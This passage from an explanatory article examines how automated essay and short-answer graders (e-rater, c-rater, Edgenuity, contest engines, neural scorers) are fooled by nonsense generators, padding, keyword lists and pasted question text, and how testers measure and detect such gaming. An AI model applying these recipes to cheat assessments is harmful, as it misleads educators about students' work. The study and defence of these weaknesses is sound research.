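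The later study found that issue essays from mainland China were longer than average, better organised by e-rater's measure and richer in sophisticated words, as memorised text would make them. But they also had more errors in grammar, usage and mechanics than the average essay, and memorised text should have fewer. Perhaps the test takers made those errors in the sentences they wrote themselves.

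Expert raters then rescored 403 essays on which e-rater and human raters had disagreed most, including 90 issue essays from mainland China and argument essays from three groups of test takers. Their review suggested that e-rater penalised language errors too little, gave too much credit for length and occasionally gave too little for content. It would therefore overrate a long essay with many mistakes even if the essay contained no memorised text. Coaching is a plausible cause of the gap, but these studies don't establish it because they compare group averages.

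ETS initially kept the gap between human and machine scores out of the reported scores. According to Wendler and Bridgeman, it used e-rater only to check the human score. If the two scores were within half a point of each other, the human score stood. Otherwise, a second person read the essay. ETS did this partly because averaging human and machine scores could have introduced a serious bias. Under the averaging rule ETS had adopted by 2020, a smaller inflation of the machine score would partly raise the reported score.

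Besides checking essays for similarity, ETS rewrote its questions to discourage memorised text. In one version of an argument question, for example, test takers must examine the argument's unstated assumptions, and in another they must explain what evidence would strengthen or weaken it, so a general essay on the topic would not answer either version. The rewritten questions rely mainly on human raters to be effective, because the e-rater model that ETS adopted for the GRE left out the two topic-vocabulary features and gave the same credit for form whichever question the test taker had answered.

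## The BABEL nonsense essays and the detector built to catch them

Many of the writers who took up ETS's challenge in 2001 were specialists in language or writing, so defenders of machine scoring could reply that experts might fool the software but students couldn't. *BABEL Generator*, a page on Perelman's website, says he heard this reply so often that he decided to test it by using a computer as the writer, since a computer is less intelligent than any student.

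BABEL stands for Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator. Perelman developed it in 2014 with three undergraduates, Louis Sobel and Damien Jiang of MIT and Milo Beckman of Harvard. They met once a week, finished in four weeks, and based the design largely on the e-rater features that Attali and Burstein had published.

### How BABEL writes an essay

BABEL takes one to three keywords and returns an essay of about 500 words. According to Cahill and colleagues, it is based on the Dada Engine, a program that generates random text from a set of rules called a grammar. One rule might build an essay from an introduction, some body paragraphs and a conclusion. Another might build the introduction from certain kinds of sentence, and further rules provide sentences with blanks in them. The program chooses among the rules at random and fills the blanks from word lists.

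The blanks are easy to spot when you compare two outputs. An essay generated from "snow" and "holidays" contains the sentence "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" Another BABEL essay uses the same template to ask why imaginativeness is "so pulverous to happenstance". In both essays, the next sentence begins "The reply to this query is that". The fixed words keep the syntax looking correct whatever fills the blanks, but nothing makes the inserted words fit together.

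The keywords and their synonyms recur throughout, so the essay appears to stay on its subject. An essay about a national curriculum mentions students, pupils and an "educatee". But BABEL can't identify which meaning of a keyword the user intended. In a radio interview described in *Computerized Grading* (Cody, 2014), the host suggested the topic "Fair Elections Act". BABEL began its essay with a fun fair, and the scoring program gave it 5.4 out of 6.

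BABEL works like the memorised templates that students use, but it has many more blanks and fills them with random rare words instead of the topic. It also makes mistakes in English, such as "neutrinoes" and "a affirmation" in one essay that e-rater gave a 6.

### The scores Perelman got from e-rater

Perelman says ETS would give him direct access to e-rater only if he let the company review his presentations and publications about it. He instead paid to use ScoreItNow, ETS's GRE practice site. The site accepted essays of up to 1,000 words, about twice BABEL's usual output. To make each longer essay, Perelman generated two from the same keywords and randomly interleaved their paragraphs.

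He obtained scores for 19 pairs of essays, each with one issue essay and one argument essay. No essay scored below 4, and 16 of the 38 scored 6. Of those 16, 14 were between 950 and 999 words long. Perelman published the length and score of every essay, and sorting them by length gives this table:

| Length in words | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 481–558 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
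| 621–946 | 12 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 955–998 | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

BABEL's rare words and tidy syntax were enough to earn a 4 at about 500 words, and doubling the length usually added one or two points. Greater writing ability can't explain the longer essays' higher scores, since all 38 essays were equally meaningless.

BABEL's issue essays averaged 5.4 and its argument essays 5.3, even though an argument essay is supposed to evaluate a particular piece of reasoning and BABEL had only a few keywords to work from. The similar scores are less surprising given that ETS's GRE model left out the topic-vocabulary features.

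The sample is small and covers only eight questions, and Perelman chose the lengths himself. He didn't have human raters score the nonsense, but this matters little because no trained rater would give these essays a 6. A bigger problem is that he didn't submit good-faith essays on the same questions, so the experiment can't show how much a real student would gain from longer words or more paragraphs.

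Another essay, of 1,071 words, received a 0 and a notice that it was too long to score accurately, the only warning in Perelman's published list.

Perelman's team also got high scores from three other engines: LightSide, the classroom version of Vantage's IntelliMetric, and EASE, which MIT developed for the online course provider edX. His 2020 article gives detailed results only for e-rater. In 2012, Pearson had refused to let him try its Intelligent Essay Assessor because he wanted "to show why it doesn't work".

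### ETS's larger test

Cahill and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a much larger scale. They took 20 questions from each of five writing tasks, picked out the key terms in each question by hand, and used BABEL to generate at least 1,000 essays per question. They report a total of 106,239 essays, although their counts for the five tasks add up to 109,211.

The paper labels the tasks A to E. Tasks A and B come from a graduate school admissions test and match the GRE's issue and argument essays. Task C is an opinion essay for people applying to teacher training. Tasks D and E come from an English proficiency test, which Perelman says is almost certainly the TOEFL. Task D is an opinion essay, and Task E is a summary that compares two sources.

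The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of the BABEL essays a 4 or 5 and flagged none of them with an advisory. The 2016 version, which added three features, gave somewhat lower scores. Many more essays on tasks A, B and D got a 3, but scores on task C changed little and those on task E didn't change at all. Perelman estimates from the paper's charts that about three-quarters of the task C essays and nearly all of the task E essays got a 5. Cahill and colleagues agree that the scores were still much higher than the essays deserved.

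Perelman adds that ETS didn't double BABEL's output as he had, and that longer essays would almost certainly have scored even higher. His own results support this, at least for the older version.

### Why the same features can expose the nonsense

To find out how BABEL essays differed from real ones, the researchers collected good-faith essays on the same 100 questions, chosen so that the two groups had similar e-rater scores. They then compared the groups on each feature with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two sets of values have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap at all.

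The statistic was 1.00 for vocabulary sophistication on all five tasks, 0.97 to 0.99 for word length, and 0.97 to 1.00 for the overall measure of grammaticality. The grammaticality measure depends on how often words occur together, and phrases like "boisterous to gluttony" are presumably very rare. The statistic was only 0.21 to 0.37 for mechanics, which includes spelling, because good writers make few such errors and BABEL's designers tried to avoid them altogether.

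The new discourse coherence feature did poorly on task B, where its statistic was 0.22 and meaningless essays had much the same values as real ones. BABEL's essays contain plenty of the transition words that this feature detects, and their repeated keywords and synonyms probably form lexical chains.

E-rater's weighted sum can't account for a value being abnormal. In the earlier worked example of e-rater's formula, word rarity had an average of 50, a standard deviation of 8 and a weight of 0.08, and the scaling constant was 2. An essay with a rarity of 58 is one standard deviation above average and gains 2 × 0.08 × 1, or 0.16 points. An essay with a rarity of 90 is five standard deviations above average and gains 0.80 points. If no student has ever written an essay with a rarity above 80, the second essay should raise suspicion, but the formula gives it five times as much credit as the first.

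A decision tree can treat the two essays differently. It sorts essays by a series of yes-or-no tests, one of which could be whether rarity exceeds 80. If every training essay above 80 came from BABEL, the tree labels any new essay above 80 as BABEL-generated.

Cahill and colleagues trained a random forest on e-rater's own features, using 165,070 essays, a little over half of them from BABEL. The forest correctly classified every essay in a separate test set of 41,260, which contained 21,851 BABEL essays and 19,409 good-faith ones. The features e-rater already computed were therefore enough to recognise these BABEL essays, even though its scoring formula had used the same features to give them high marks.

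The researchers divided the essays at random, so the training and test sets both contained output from the same program on the same questions, which made the test easier. The perfect result doesn't show how the detector would do with a different generator, or with an essay that mixes nonsense with meaningful writing.

### The detector on real exam essays

A detector that mistook unusual students for BABEL would do more harm than good. Cahill and colleagues therefore ran theirs on 434,656 essays from actual high-stakes tests. This table gives the number it flagged, with the scores that human raters had originally given those essays:

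| Task | Essays | Flagged | Human score 0 or unscorable | Human score 1 | Human score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70,874 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 71,023 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 10,749 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 142,888 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 139,122 | 76 | 48 | 27 | 1 |

That makes 90 flags, or about one for every 4,800 essays. The paper's abstract reports 76 flags among 434,656 essays, but 76 is the count for task E alone. The abstract also omits the one flagged essay with a human score of 2.

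All but two of the flagged essays came from the English proficiency test, whose test takers are more likely to choose odd words by mistake. Human raters had already found nearly all the flagged essays very weak or unscorable, so a second human reading would be unlikely to harm those writers.

One flagged essay reproduced in the paper may be a case of real gaming. It is full of misspellings, but it also calls the "reading" section the "perusing" section and says a flatworm has no "characteristic predators" instead of no "natural predators". These look like the work of a program that swaps words for synonyms. Perhaps the test taker had memorised a model answer disguised this way, though the researchers don't suggest it.

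The results are of little use for estimating how much gaming the detector misses, because nobody had checked the other 434,566 essays for padding or memorised vocabulary, and the detector had no examples of either to learn from.

### Measuring whether the words belong together

Cahill and colleagues also tried a more general approach, based on whether an essay's words are related in meaning. BABEL's prose would be just as incoherent in plain words. They point out that "Why is holiday so rowdy to greed?" makes no more sense than the BABEL sentence it simplifies. A generator that used common words would lose some credit for vocabulary, but it might escape a detector that relies on rare words.

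Their measure uses word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. The researchers used ready-made vectors of 300 numbers each, trained on 100 billion words of Google News. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so "snow" should be closer to "winter" than to "gluttony". The program compares every pair of content words in an essay and takes the average:

cohesion = average of cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) over all pairs of content words

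Here vᵢ and vⱼ are the vectors of two words, and a higher cosine means the words are more similar. Content words are those left after removing numbers and 54 very common words such as "the" and "of".

On task D, the opinion essay, BABEL's essays averaged 0.093 (SD 0.003) and the good-faith essays averaged 0.132 (SD 0.016). The two groups barely overlapped, with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.98. On task E, BABEL's essays again averaged 0.093, but the good-faith essays averaged only 0.103 (SD 0.011), and the statistic fell to 0.60.

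Suppose ETS flagged every essay with a cohesion below 0.099, which is two standard deviations above BABEL's average. If the values follow a bell curve, that would catch about 98 percent of BABEL essays on either task. It would also flag about 2 percent of the good-faith essays on task D and more than a third of those on task E. Two percent of the task D exam essays is nearly 3,000, compared with the 12 that the random forest flagged.

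Task E was also where BABEL's scores had held up best against the 2016 version of e-rater, so the general measure was weakest on the task where ETS most needed it. The paper doesn't explain why the real essays on that task had low cohesion. Their writers had to summarise two sources on an assigned subject, and the sources' technical terms may have had little in common with the everyday words around them.

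An average over pairs of words also ignores their order, so shuffling a good essay's words would not change its cohesion score. A list of closely related keywords would probably score higher than a real essay, which needs some less related words to say anything about the topic. The measure might catch random vocabulary, but it would not protect against keyword stuffing by itself. Cahill and colleagues suggest the measure as a possible addition to the detector.

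### What happens to a flagged essay

The BABEL detector was added to the older advisories for repetition, off-topic writing and unusual length. Perelman also lists flags for restating the question and for a structure that e-rater can't analyse. Zhang, Chen and Ruan (2016), in *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty*, found that some flags were more consistent than others at identifying responses that e-rater and human raters were likely to score differently.

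On high-stakes tests, a person reads the essay before e-rater does. Yoon, Cahill and colleagues (2018), in *Atypical Inputs in Educational Applications*, describe the sequence at ETS:

1. A human rater reads the essay. If it is gibberish or off topic, it goes to a second person and e-rater never scores it.
2. If the first rater gives it a valid score, e-rater checks for text that isn't English by looking for unusual sequences of parts of speech.
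3. E-rater computes its features and compares the essay with those used to train it. It flags an essay that differs too much in length, vocabulary or other respects.
4. E-rater also flags an essay if one of its own components, such as the program that analyses sentence structure, reports that its output may be unreliable.

Essays flagged in the last two steps go to another person. Yoon and colleagues counted the flags in more than 2 million essays from an English proficiency test with final scores from 0 to 5. Human raters stopped 0.47 percent of the essays, and the average final score of these was 0.04. The check for dissimilar essays flagged 0.95 percent, with an average of 2.65. Many of those were evidently ordinary essays, which ETS accepts because it would rather have a person read too many essays than too few.

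The older flags missed every BABEL essay in ETS's study, which is odd because BABEL's vocabulary is so unlike any student's. One possible reason is that e-rater checks for off-topic writing by comparing an essay's words with those in other essays, and BABEL repeats the question's key terms. ETS may also have set the thresholds loosely to avoid flagging good writers.

When a practice site or classroom program has no human rater to take over, the software can withhold the score or give one with a warning. San José State University's *Criterion FAQ* says that ETS's classroom service posts an advisory when it can't score an essay accurately, usually because the essay is too short, off topic or unusual in its vocabulary. For BABEL essays, Cahill and colleagues recommend a 0 when no person is available. Their detector makes the most difference in these cases, since the practice site that gave Perelman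 his sixes had no human rater to overrule e-rater.

### What the detector solves

Cahill and colleagues agree with Perelman that test takers are unlikely to reproduce BABEL essays in an exam, even from memory. They also cite ETS's rule for large gaps between human and machine scores. Andreas Oranje, a vice president at ETS, described the rule in an interview with Scott for *Automated test grading has moved way past Scantron bubble sheets* (2020).

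Perelman therefore calls the detector "a solution in search of a problem" and suspects that its purpose is public relations. He built BABEL to show that e-rater's scores don't depend on meaning, and he argues that flagging BABEL's output doesn't fix that fault. A student who pads an essay and adds memorised long words uses the same strategy as BABEL, but Perelman thinks the detector will almost certainly miss that student's essay.

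The way the detector works supports him on this point. It raises so few false alarms because BABEL's feature values lie outside the range of real essays. A student who replaces 20 words and adds a memorised paragraph will probably stay inside that range, so the detector would not flag the essay, but the changes would still raise the weighted sum. Yoon and colleagues at ETS acknowledge that gaming may cause only "subtle differences in feature values", which can inflate a score without making any part of the software fail.

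Perelman's claim about how much students could gain is less certain, because BABEL's essays are far more extreme than any student's. Cahill and colleagues doubt that an essay with only a little nonsense would fool e-rater as well, and they cite ETS's word-substitution experiment. Perelman's own table suggests that length is the more useful half of the strategy, and an exam's time limit restricts how much a student can write. Neither side tested essays that were partly nonsense, which would have largely settled the question.

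Perelman also argues that an engine that gives gibberish a 5 has no place in tests of English or of future teachers, and that ETS should stop using it there immediately. ETS's rule for large gaps between human and machine scores answers part of this objection, because a person would give the essay a 0 or 1 and ETS would drop the 5. But a padded essay of middling quality is much less likely to trigger the rule.

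Cahill and colleagues concede that they addressed only one strategy, and that developers usually respond to each new trick after someone has found it. Pearson has had the same experience with memorised templates. Samant and colleagues compare their detector's decline between updates to spam filtering and fraud detection, where people also change their methods once a filter appears. Pearson now searches automatically for new templates as well as collecting them from the web.

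Some methods don't require an example of the trick in advance. Pearson's Intelligent Essay Assessor looks for responses that are unusual in some respect, and Pearson can make the check stricter for important tests. Yoon and colleagues describe another research system that estimates how uncertain each of its scores is, so that a person can read the responses with doubtful scores. Either method might catch essays from a new nonsense generator, but a lightly padded essay that resembles thousands of others would probably get past both.

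For the longer term, Cahill and colleagues favour improving the score itself by adding features for aspects of good writing that e-rater misses. They propose checking whether a verb suits its subject and object, which might catch nonsense in individual sentences. In December 2023, ETS patented the earlier method, which compares the feature values of nonsense essays with those of good-faith essays and trains a classifier on the difference. ETS therefore needs a collection of nonsense essays before it can build the detector.

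## Keyword and concept matching in short-answer grading

Essay scorers such as e-rater mostly measure how well an essay is written, but a short-answer grader should give full marks to one clumsy sentence that contains the right fact. Long words and connecting phrases therefore help less, and anyone gaming the grader has to guess which facts or words it checks for.

### The Edgenuity case

The simplest short-answer grader searches for words on a list. In September 2020, when many American students were learning online because of the pandemic, Monica Chin reported in The Verge that students had worked out how to beat one used by Edgenuity, an online course provider. More than 20,000 schools used Edgenuity's platform. Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams* quotes much of Chin's report.

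Lazare Simmons, a 12-year-old at a virtual school in Los Angeles, got 50 out of 100 on his first history homework within seconds of handing it in. His mother, Dana Simmons, who teaches history at the University of California, looked at the correct answers Edgenuity displayed afterwards and guessed that the software was searching for keywords. From then on, Lazare answered each question with two sentences and a list of words that seemed relevant, usually taken from the article or video the question was about. His mother tweeted that this earned "100% on every assignment", according to The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm*.

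*A Seventh Grader Kicks Edgenuity's Dumb Robograding Butt* (2020), a post on the education blog Curmudgucation, reproduces an answer to a question about how Constantinople's location helped it grow wealthy. The answer explains that the city lay between the Aegean and the Black Sea, and between Europe and Asia Minor, which made it a hub for trade. It ends with the words "Profit Diversity Spain Gaul China India Africa".

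Edgenuity had published its scoring rules on its website. On some questions, an answer got 100 percent if it contained at least one keyword and 0 percent otherwise. On others, the percentage depended on how many keywords the answer contained. Neither rule took marks off for wrong words, so adding "Spain" and "Gaul" could raise a score but not lower it.

The Constantinople answer is weak evidence of a fault, because its two sentences answer the question reasonably well and a teacher might have given them full marks without the list. Another student told The Verge that they had pasted the question, which contains no answer, into the answer box throughout the previous semester and got full credit "pretty much every time". Another submitted batches of related words when "completely clueless", which worked "more often than not". These are students' own accounts and nobody ran a controlled test,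 but they match what the published rules would produce.

Slashdot's *These Students Figured Out Their Tests Were Graded by AI* (2020) reports that Edgenuity didn't respond to The Verge's repeated requests for comment. The company told NPR's programme Here & Now that its algorithms were not meant to "supplant" teachers' grading, "only to provide scoring guidance to teachers". Teachers could override the grades, and any teacher who read the Constantinople answer would notice the list. But the software had already marked that answer as perfect, which gave a busy teacher little reason to open it. One student said that if teachers were looking at the responses, "they didn't care". Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system* notes that short-answer questions made up only a small part of students' work, so the damage to final grades was probably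 limited.

Defenders of machine scoring often reply that answers like these aren't good-faith attempts. Curmudgucation argues that this misses the point, because when software can't read their answers, students learn, in this case in about a day, that writing a proper one is a waste of time.

### Why a keyword list rewards guessing

Under the rule that gives full marks for a single keyword, a student with no idea of the answer needs only one lucky guess. Suppose each word the student adds has a 20 percent chance of being on the list. The Constantinople answer ended with seven such words, and the chance that at least one of seven independent guesses is right is

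1 − 0.8⁷ = 0.79

With 15 guesses it is 0.96. The rule that counts keywords demands more correct guesses, but extra words still cost nothing.

The same list can fail a student who knows the answer. A student who writes that merchants had to pass through the city and pay to do so has made the point without using "trade", "wealth" or "profit". Missing keywords may also explain Lazare's first grade.

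### How c-rater matches ideas

ETS built c-rater to recognise an idea in whatever words a student uses. Leacock, Chodorow and colleagues (2003), in *System for rating constructed responses based on concepts and a model answer*, describe an early version in a patent application. An expert writes a model answer, and the program converts both the model answer and the student's answer into a common form before comparing them:

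1. It splits the student's answer into sentences. If a sentence contains two ideas joined by a word such as "and", it splits that too.
2. It labels each word's part of speech and groups the words into phrases.
3. It extracts each verb together with its subject and object.
4. It replaces each pronoun with the noun it refers to.
5. It reduces each word to its root.
6. It looks for synonyms of the words in the model answer, using a general thesaurus and a technical one built from the text that the question covers. It treats two words as similar if they tend to appear alongside the same other words.
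7. It counts the matches between the two converted answers, and the student passes if the count exceeds a threshold.

By 2009, c-rater also corrected spelling and then checked separately for each concept in the rubric. In *c-rater*, Sukkarieh and Blackmore (2009) give the example of a biology question that asks for two common ways the body maintains homeostasis, or a stable internal state, during exercise. The rubric lists sweating, dilation of blood vessels and increased circulation. A student gets 1 point for one of them and 2 points for two or more.

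For each concept, a person writes model sentences, marks the words an answer must contain and chooses acceptable synonyms. One model sentence for sweating is "to release moisture", and a student may write "discharge" instead of "release". This took a lot of time and labour for every new question. Svetlana Stoyanchev and a co-author later automated the process and found that c-rater was about as accurate with the automated models as with handmade ones.

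The program compares every sentence in the student's answer with every model sentence and estimates the probability that the two match. It was trained on 1,000 pairs of sentences that people had labelled as matching or not. The estimate depends on factors including how many required words are missing, whether the subject and object play the right roles, and whether one sentence negates what the other asserts. A probability of at least 0.5 counts as a match.

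### Three answers to one question

Suppose a test asks why the number of rabbits on an island fell, and the model sentence is "Foxes ate the rabbits". A keyword grader searches for "fox", "eat" and "rabbit" in any grammatical form and gives a third of the marks for each. C-rater's required words are the same three. The question and answers are invented, and the last column gives the result c-rater's design should produce.

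| Answer | Keyword grader | C-rater |
|---|---|---|
| "rabbits predator foxes island eat" | 3 of 3 | Reject |
| "They were devoured by foxes." | 1 of 3 | Accept |
| "The rabbits ate the foxes." | 3 of 3 | Reject |

The keyword grader gives full marks to the two bad answers and a third of the marks to the good one. For the good answer, c-rater should replace "they" with "rabbits" from the question, find "devour" among the synonyms for "eat", and identify the foxes as the eaters even though the sentence is in the passive.

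The reversed sentence closely resembles an example from Sukkarieh and Blackmore. Their model sentence is "Peter threw the ball", and the student's answer, after c-rater corrects two typing errors, is "Peter was thrown by the ball". The answer contains every required word but swaps the roles of subject and object. C-rater calculated a match probability of 0.3685 and rejected the answer, though not by a wide margin.

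C-rater is less certain to reject the keyword list. As written, the list doesn't have a subject, verb and object in the right places. But c-rater has to tolerate bad grammar because students write it, and a list that contained "fox eat rabbit" in that order would look like a sentence with missing word endings. A human grader might accept that too.

Some concepts also have no internal structure to check. The single word "sweating" is a complete model sentence for the homeostasis question. A student could write "sweating, shivering, yawning, dilation of blood vessels" and get both points. A list is a fair way to answer, since the question only asks students to identify two things, but the two wrong guesses don't lower this student's score. Test developers can guard against the wrong guesses they foresee. Fife writes in *Using mathematics to improve the automated scoring of short constructed-response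 answers* that a c-rater model can also specify concepts that should be absent.

When a concept depends on a relation between words, gaming c-rater requires knowledge close to what the question tests. A student who knows only that the answer involves foxes, rabbits and eating can get credit from the keyword grader, but needs to know which animal ate the other to get credit from c-rater.

### C-rater's errors

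In two early trials, on a national assessment and a state test in Indiana, c-rater agreed with human graders about 84 percent of the time. Sukkarieh and Blackmore tested the later version on 12 reading and mathematics questions answered by seventh and eighth graders in Maine. They built each question's model from 130 to 150 answers and tested it on about 60 to 114 others. On average across the 12 questions, c-rater gave the same score as a human rater on 85 percent of answers, while two human raters matched each other on 90 percent. The average unweighted kappa was 0.72 for c-rater and 0.82 for the human raters.

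Agreement varied widely between questions, which the averages don't show. On one reading question, c-rater matched the human raters on 69 percent of answers, while the raters matched each other on 91 percent. On another, c-rater agreed with the raters slightly more often than they agreed with each other.

Many of the errors were correct answers that c-rater didn't recognise. Students misspelled words in ways the program couldn't correct, used synonyms nobody had listed, or gave a definition instead of the term in the model. C-rater couldn't match "not owning land" to a sentence saying that the British "prevented them from owning lands", because it didn't treat "prevented" as a kind of "not". It also credited some wrong answers because the model sentences were too general.

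Two other weaknesses could help someone game the test. C-rater favoured long, badly written sentences over several short ones, so a student might gain by running every likely term together into one sentence. It also had trouble detecting statements that contradicted a correct answer unless someone had listed them in advance, so an unsure student could try giving two contradictory answers. Sukkarieh and Blackmore didn't test either strategy. C-rater gives each score a confidence rating and sends answers with low ratings to a person, but a gamed answer won't necessarily get a low rating.

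### Scorers that learn their own keywords

C-rater needs questions whose answers a person can list in advance. Higgins, Brew and colleagues (2014), in *Is getting the right answer just about choosing the right words?*, contrast two real test questions. A British science test asked why some wildflowers have a strong scent and bright petals, and the expected answer was "To attract insects". A Maryland test asked how cows, grasses and bacteria interact in an environment, which students could answer well in many different ways.

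An alternative is to let a statistical model learn from scored answers which words predict a high score. In 2012 the Hewlett Foundation paid for a contest to find the best such scorers, as part of the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP). The 256 teams had about 17,000 human-scored answers to learn from, covering ten questions in science, biology and English. The average answer length was between 23 and 59 words, depending on the question, and scores went from 0 to 2 or 0 to 3. Prize winners had to release their software as open source.

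All five prize-winning teams relied heavily on which words and word sequences an answer contained. The winner, Luis Tandalla, also wrote search patterns by hand for many of the key ideas in each question. This took a lot of work and improved kappa by less than 0.01 over the runner-up, who didn't write any.

A model like this is in effect a long keyword list with a learned weight for each word. If students who understand osmosis write "membrane" and "concentration" more often, the model gives those words positive weights, whether or not an answer uses them sensibly. Higgins, Brew and colleagues expect such a system to fail once sophisticated test takers start looking for easy ways to score well.

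### Measuring the score lift

Higgins and Heilman wanted testers to measure this risk before a scorer is used, and they showed how with the open-source ASAP engines. The related ETS patent by Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019) describes the method and some of the results.

The score lift is the average change in score when a program applies one gaming strategy, such as adding 15 words from the question, to every answer:

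score lift = (1/N) × Σ [Score(s(Rᵢ)) − Score(Rᵢ)]

N is the number of answers, Rᵢ is one of them, and s(Rᵢ) is that answer after strategy s has altered it. If three answers score 0, 1 and 2 originally and 1, 2 and 2 after alteration, the changes are 1, 1 and 0, and the lift is 0.67.

Students can combine strategies, so the patent also defines a maximum:

maximum lift = max over all combinations c of (1/N) × Σ [Score(c(Rᵢ)) − Score(Rᵢ)]

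The tester calculates the lift for each combination and keeps the largest. This figure estimates what a coach could achieve by teaching everyone the single best recipe. A student who could choose a different recipe for each answer might do better.

The patent's test used three strategies in varying amounts:

| Strategy | Amounts tested |
|---|---|
| Repeat the whole answer | 0, 1 or 2 extra copies |
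| Add random words from the question | 0, 15 or 30 words |
| Add words from an academic vocabulary list | 0, 5, 15, 20, 25 or 30 words |

These amounts give 54 combinations, one of which leaves the answer unchanged. Trying the other 53 on ten questions and three engines takes 1,590 rounds of scoring, which is practical for software this fast. The number grows quickly with more strategies, so the patent includes shortcuts. For example, if four copies of an answer score lower than three, the program doesn't try five, six or seven.

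### One weak engine among three

The patent labels the engines LT, JZ and XC. These are the initials of three of the contest's prize winners, Luis Tandalla, J. Zbontar and X. Conort, so the engines are presumably theirs.

JZ was by far the easiest to game. On questions 4, 8, 9 and 10, the best combination raised its scores by more than 1 point on average. If the patent numbers the questions as the contest did, all four were scored from 0 to 2, which limits how much any strategy could add. If the original answers averaged 0.8, for example, the maximum lift would be 1.2 points, and a lift of more than 1 would mean that most answers ended up with full marks or close to it.

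The figure for question 10 is less trustworthy than the others. A fault in the contest's data for that question inserted spaces at random, often in the middle of words, so an engine trained on that data might handle intact words oddly.

Repetition alone did much less. Two extra copies of the answer raised JZ's scores by 0.18 points on average, and the other two engines were less susceptible. All three engines gave some extra credit for random words from the question, and JZ again gave the most. Adding these words is a milder form of the Edgenuity students' tactic of pasting in the question. Both work because good answers tend to reuse the question's terms.

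Nothing in the contest results would have singled out JZ as the weak engine:

| Engine | Kappa in the contest | What it measured | Gain from gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| LT | 0.747 | Words; handwritten patterns for key ideas | Some from question words; less than JZ from repetition |
| JZ | 0.739 | Words; groups of related words | Over 1 point on four questions |
| XC | 0.737 | Words; groups of related words; word frequency; how well formed the text is; length | Some from question words; less than JZ from repetition |

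The three engines agreed with human raters almost equally well, but repeating an answer helped more with JZ than with XC. XC measured length directly and JZ didn't, so a buyer who looked only at the agreement figures and feature lists would probably have expected XC to be the one that rewards padding. Perhaps JZ counted how often a word occurred, while the others mainly checked whether it occurred at all. A good result for one engine is therefore weak evidence about another, even if both learned from the same answers, and each engine needs its own test. JZ's results also varied so much between questions that a test on one question can't replace tests on the others.

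### Using the test before launch

In the patent's method, developers adjust the engine to counter the strategies that worked. The adjusted engine then checks live answers for those strategies and lowers the scores of answers that use them. For engines that reward length, the patent suggests flagging any answer more than four standard deviations longer than average, then sending it for review or giving it a low score or a zero.

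A threshold that loose would miss most of the padding in the test. The average answer to question 4 had about 40 words. If the standard deviation were 20 words, only answers longer than 120 words would be flagged. A 40-word answer padded with 30 words from the question would have 70 words, and three copies of the original answer would have exactly 120, so neither would be flagged. A stricter limit would catch more padding, but it would also flag students who had more to say. Checking for repeated text or runs of words that don't form sentences would be more precise.

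A low score lift can also understate how much students could gain by gaming the scorer. The program added random words, while a student would choose the most promising ones, as Lazare did when he took terms from the assigned article. The average also includes good answers, which had little or no room to improve. A student with no idea of the answer has the most to gain, so testers should report the lift separately for answers that originally scored 0. Finally, the test covers only strategies that someone thought to include. Later researchers added others, such as random characters and inserted adjectives, when they tested neural scorers.

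The maximum lift can also be too high, because a tester who tries 53 combinations and keeps the best will pick one that did well partly by luck. The exaggeration should be small with several hundred answers per question, and testing the winning combination on a fresh set of answers would remove it.

Since engines have different weaknesses, combining several may help. Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*, found that their defences worked especially well when they combined the outputs of several models by majority vote or regression. They also got promising results by instructing GPT-4, a language model, to recognise and score gamed answers. In the ETS test, a vote among LT, JZ and XC would have overruled JZ whenever the other two engines agreed on a lower score. It would have helped less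 with words copied from the question, because all three engines gave some credit for those.

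## Neural scorers trained on human scores

The contest engines learned from scored answers how much each word should count, but their builders had already decided that words were the main thing to count. A neural scorer leaves that decision to training as well. It converts a text into lists of numbers, passes them through layers of adjustable weights and outputs a score. Training changes the weights little by little to reduce the average error on responses that people have already graded:

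error = (1/N) × Σ (network's score − human score)²

Any pattern that helps a neural network match human scores can become a proxy for good writing, even if it has nothing to do with good writing. Perelman's team could design BABEL around e-rater's features because ETS had published them. A neural network has no such list, so even the people who trained it have to look for its proxies by altering essays and checking how the score changes.

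Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, found two opposite faults in a network called SkipFlow. It was overstable, meaning that its scores barely changed when they damaged an essay's content, and oversensitive, meaning that its scores changed a lot after trivial edits. When they cut one student's essay to 40 percent of its words and shuffled the remaining words, its score rose from 25 to 26 out of 30. When they added the words "loyalty gratitude friendship" to the essays on another question, every score rose, on average by half the scale.

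### Essays with unrelated text added

*Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues, 2020) reported the broadest test of overstability. It tested five scorers on 2,600 responses to eight questions from the Hewlett Foundation's essay-scoring contest. Four of the scorers were neural networks, and the fifth was EASE, the feature-based engine that BABEL had already beaten. A program altered up to 25 percent of each response. It added song lyrics, political speeches, Wikipedia sentences or false statements, repeated the student's own sentences, deleted lines, shuffled sentences or introduced grammatical errors.

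The paper concludes that replacing or padding as much as 25 percent of an essay with unrelated content didn't lower its score, and on average raised it. The scorers differed more than this suggests. EASE gave about 80 percent of the altered essays a higher score. A memory network, which compares each essay with stored examples of every grade, raised the scores of about half of the padded essays by around 30 percent of the scale and lowered the rest. SkipFlow's scores usually moved by less than 10 percent of the scale in either direction.

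The exception was LSTM-MoT, a network from 2016, which lowered the scores of 91 percent of the padded essays. It also lowered the scores of 91 percent of the essays with deleted lines and 89 percent of those with shuffled sentences, bad grammar or swapped words. These figures are so similar that the network may have been marking down almost any edited essay. The study did not include edits that improved an essay, such as adding a good argument, for comparison.

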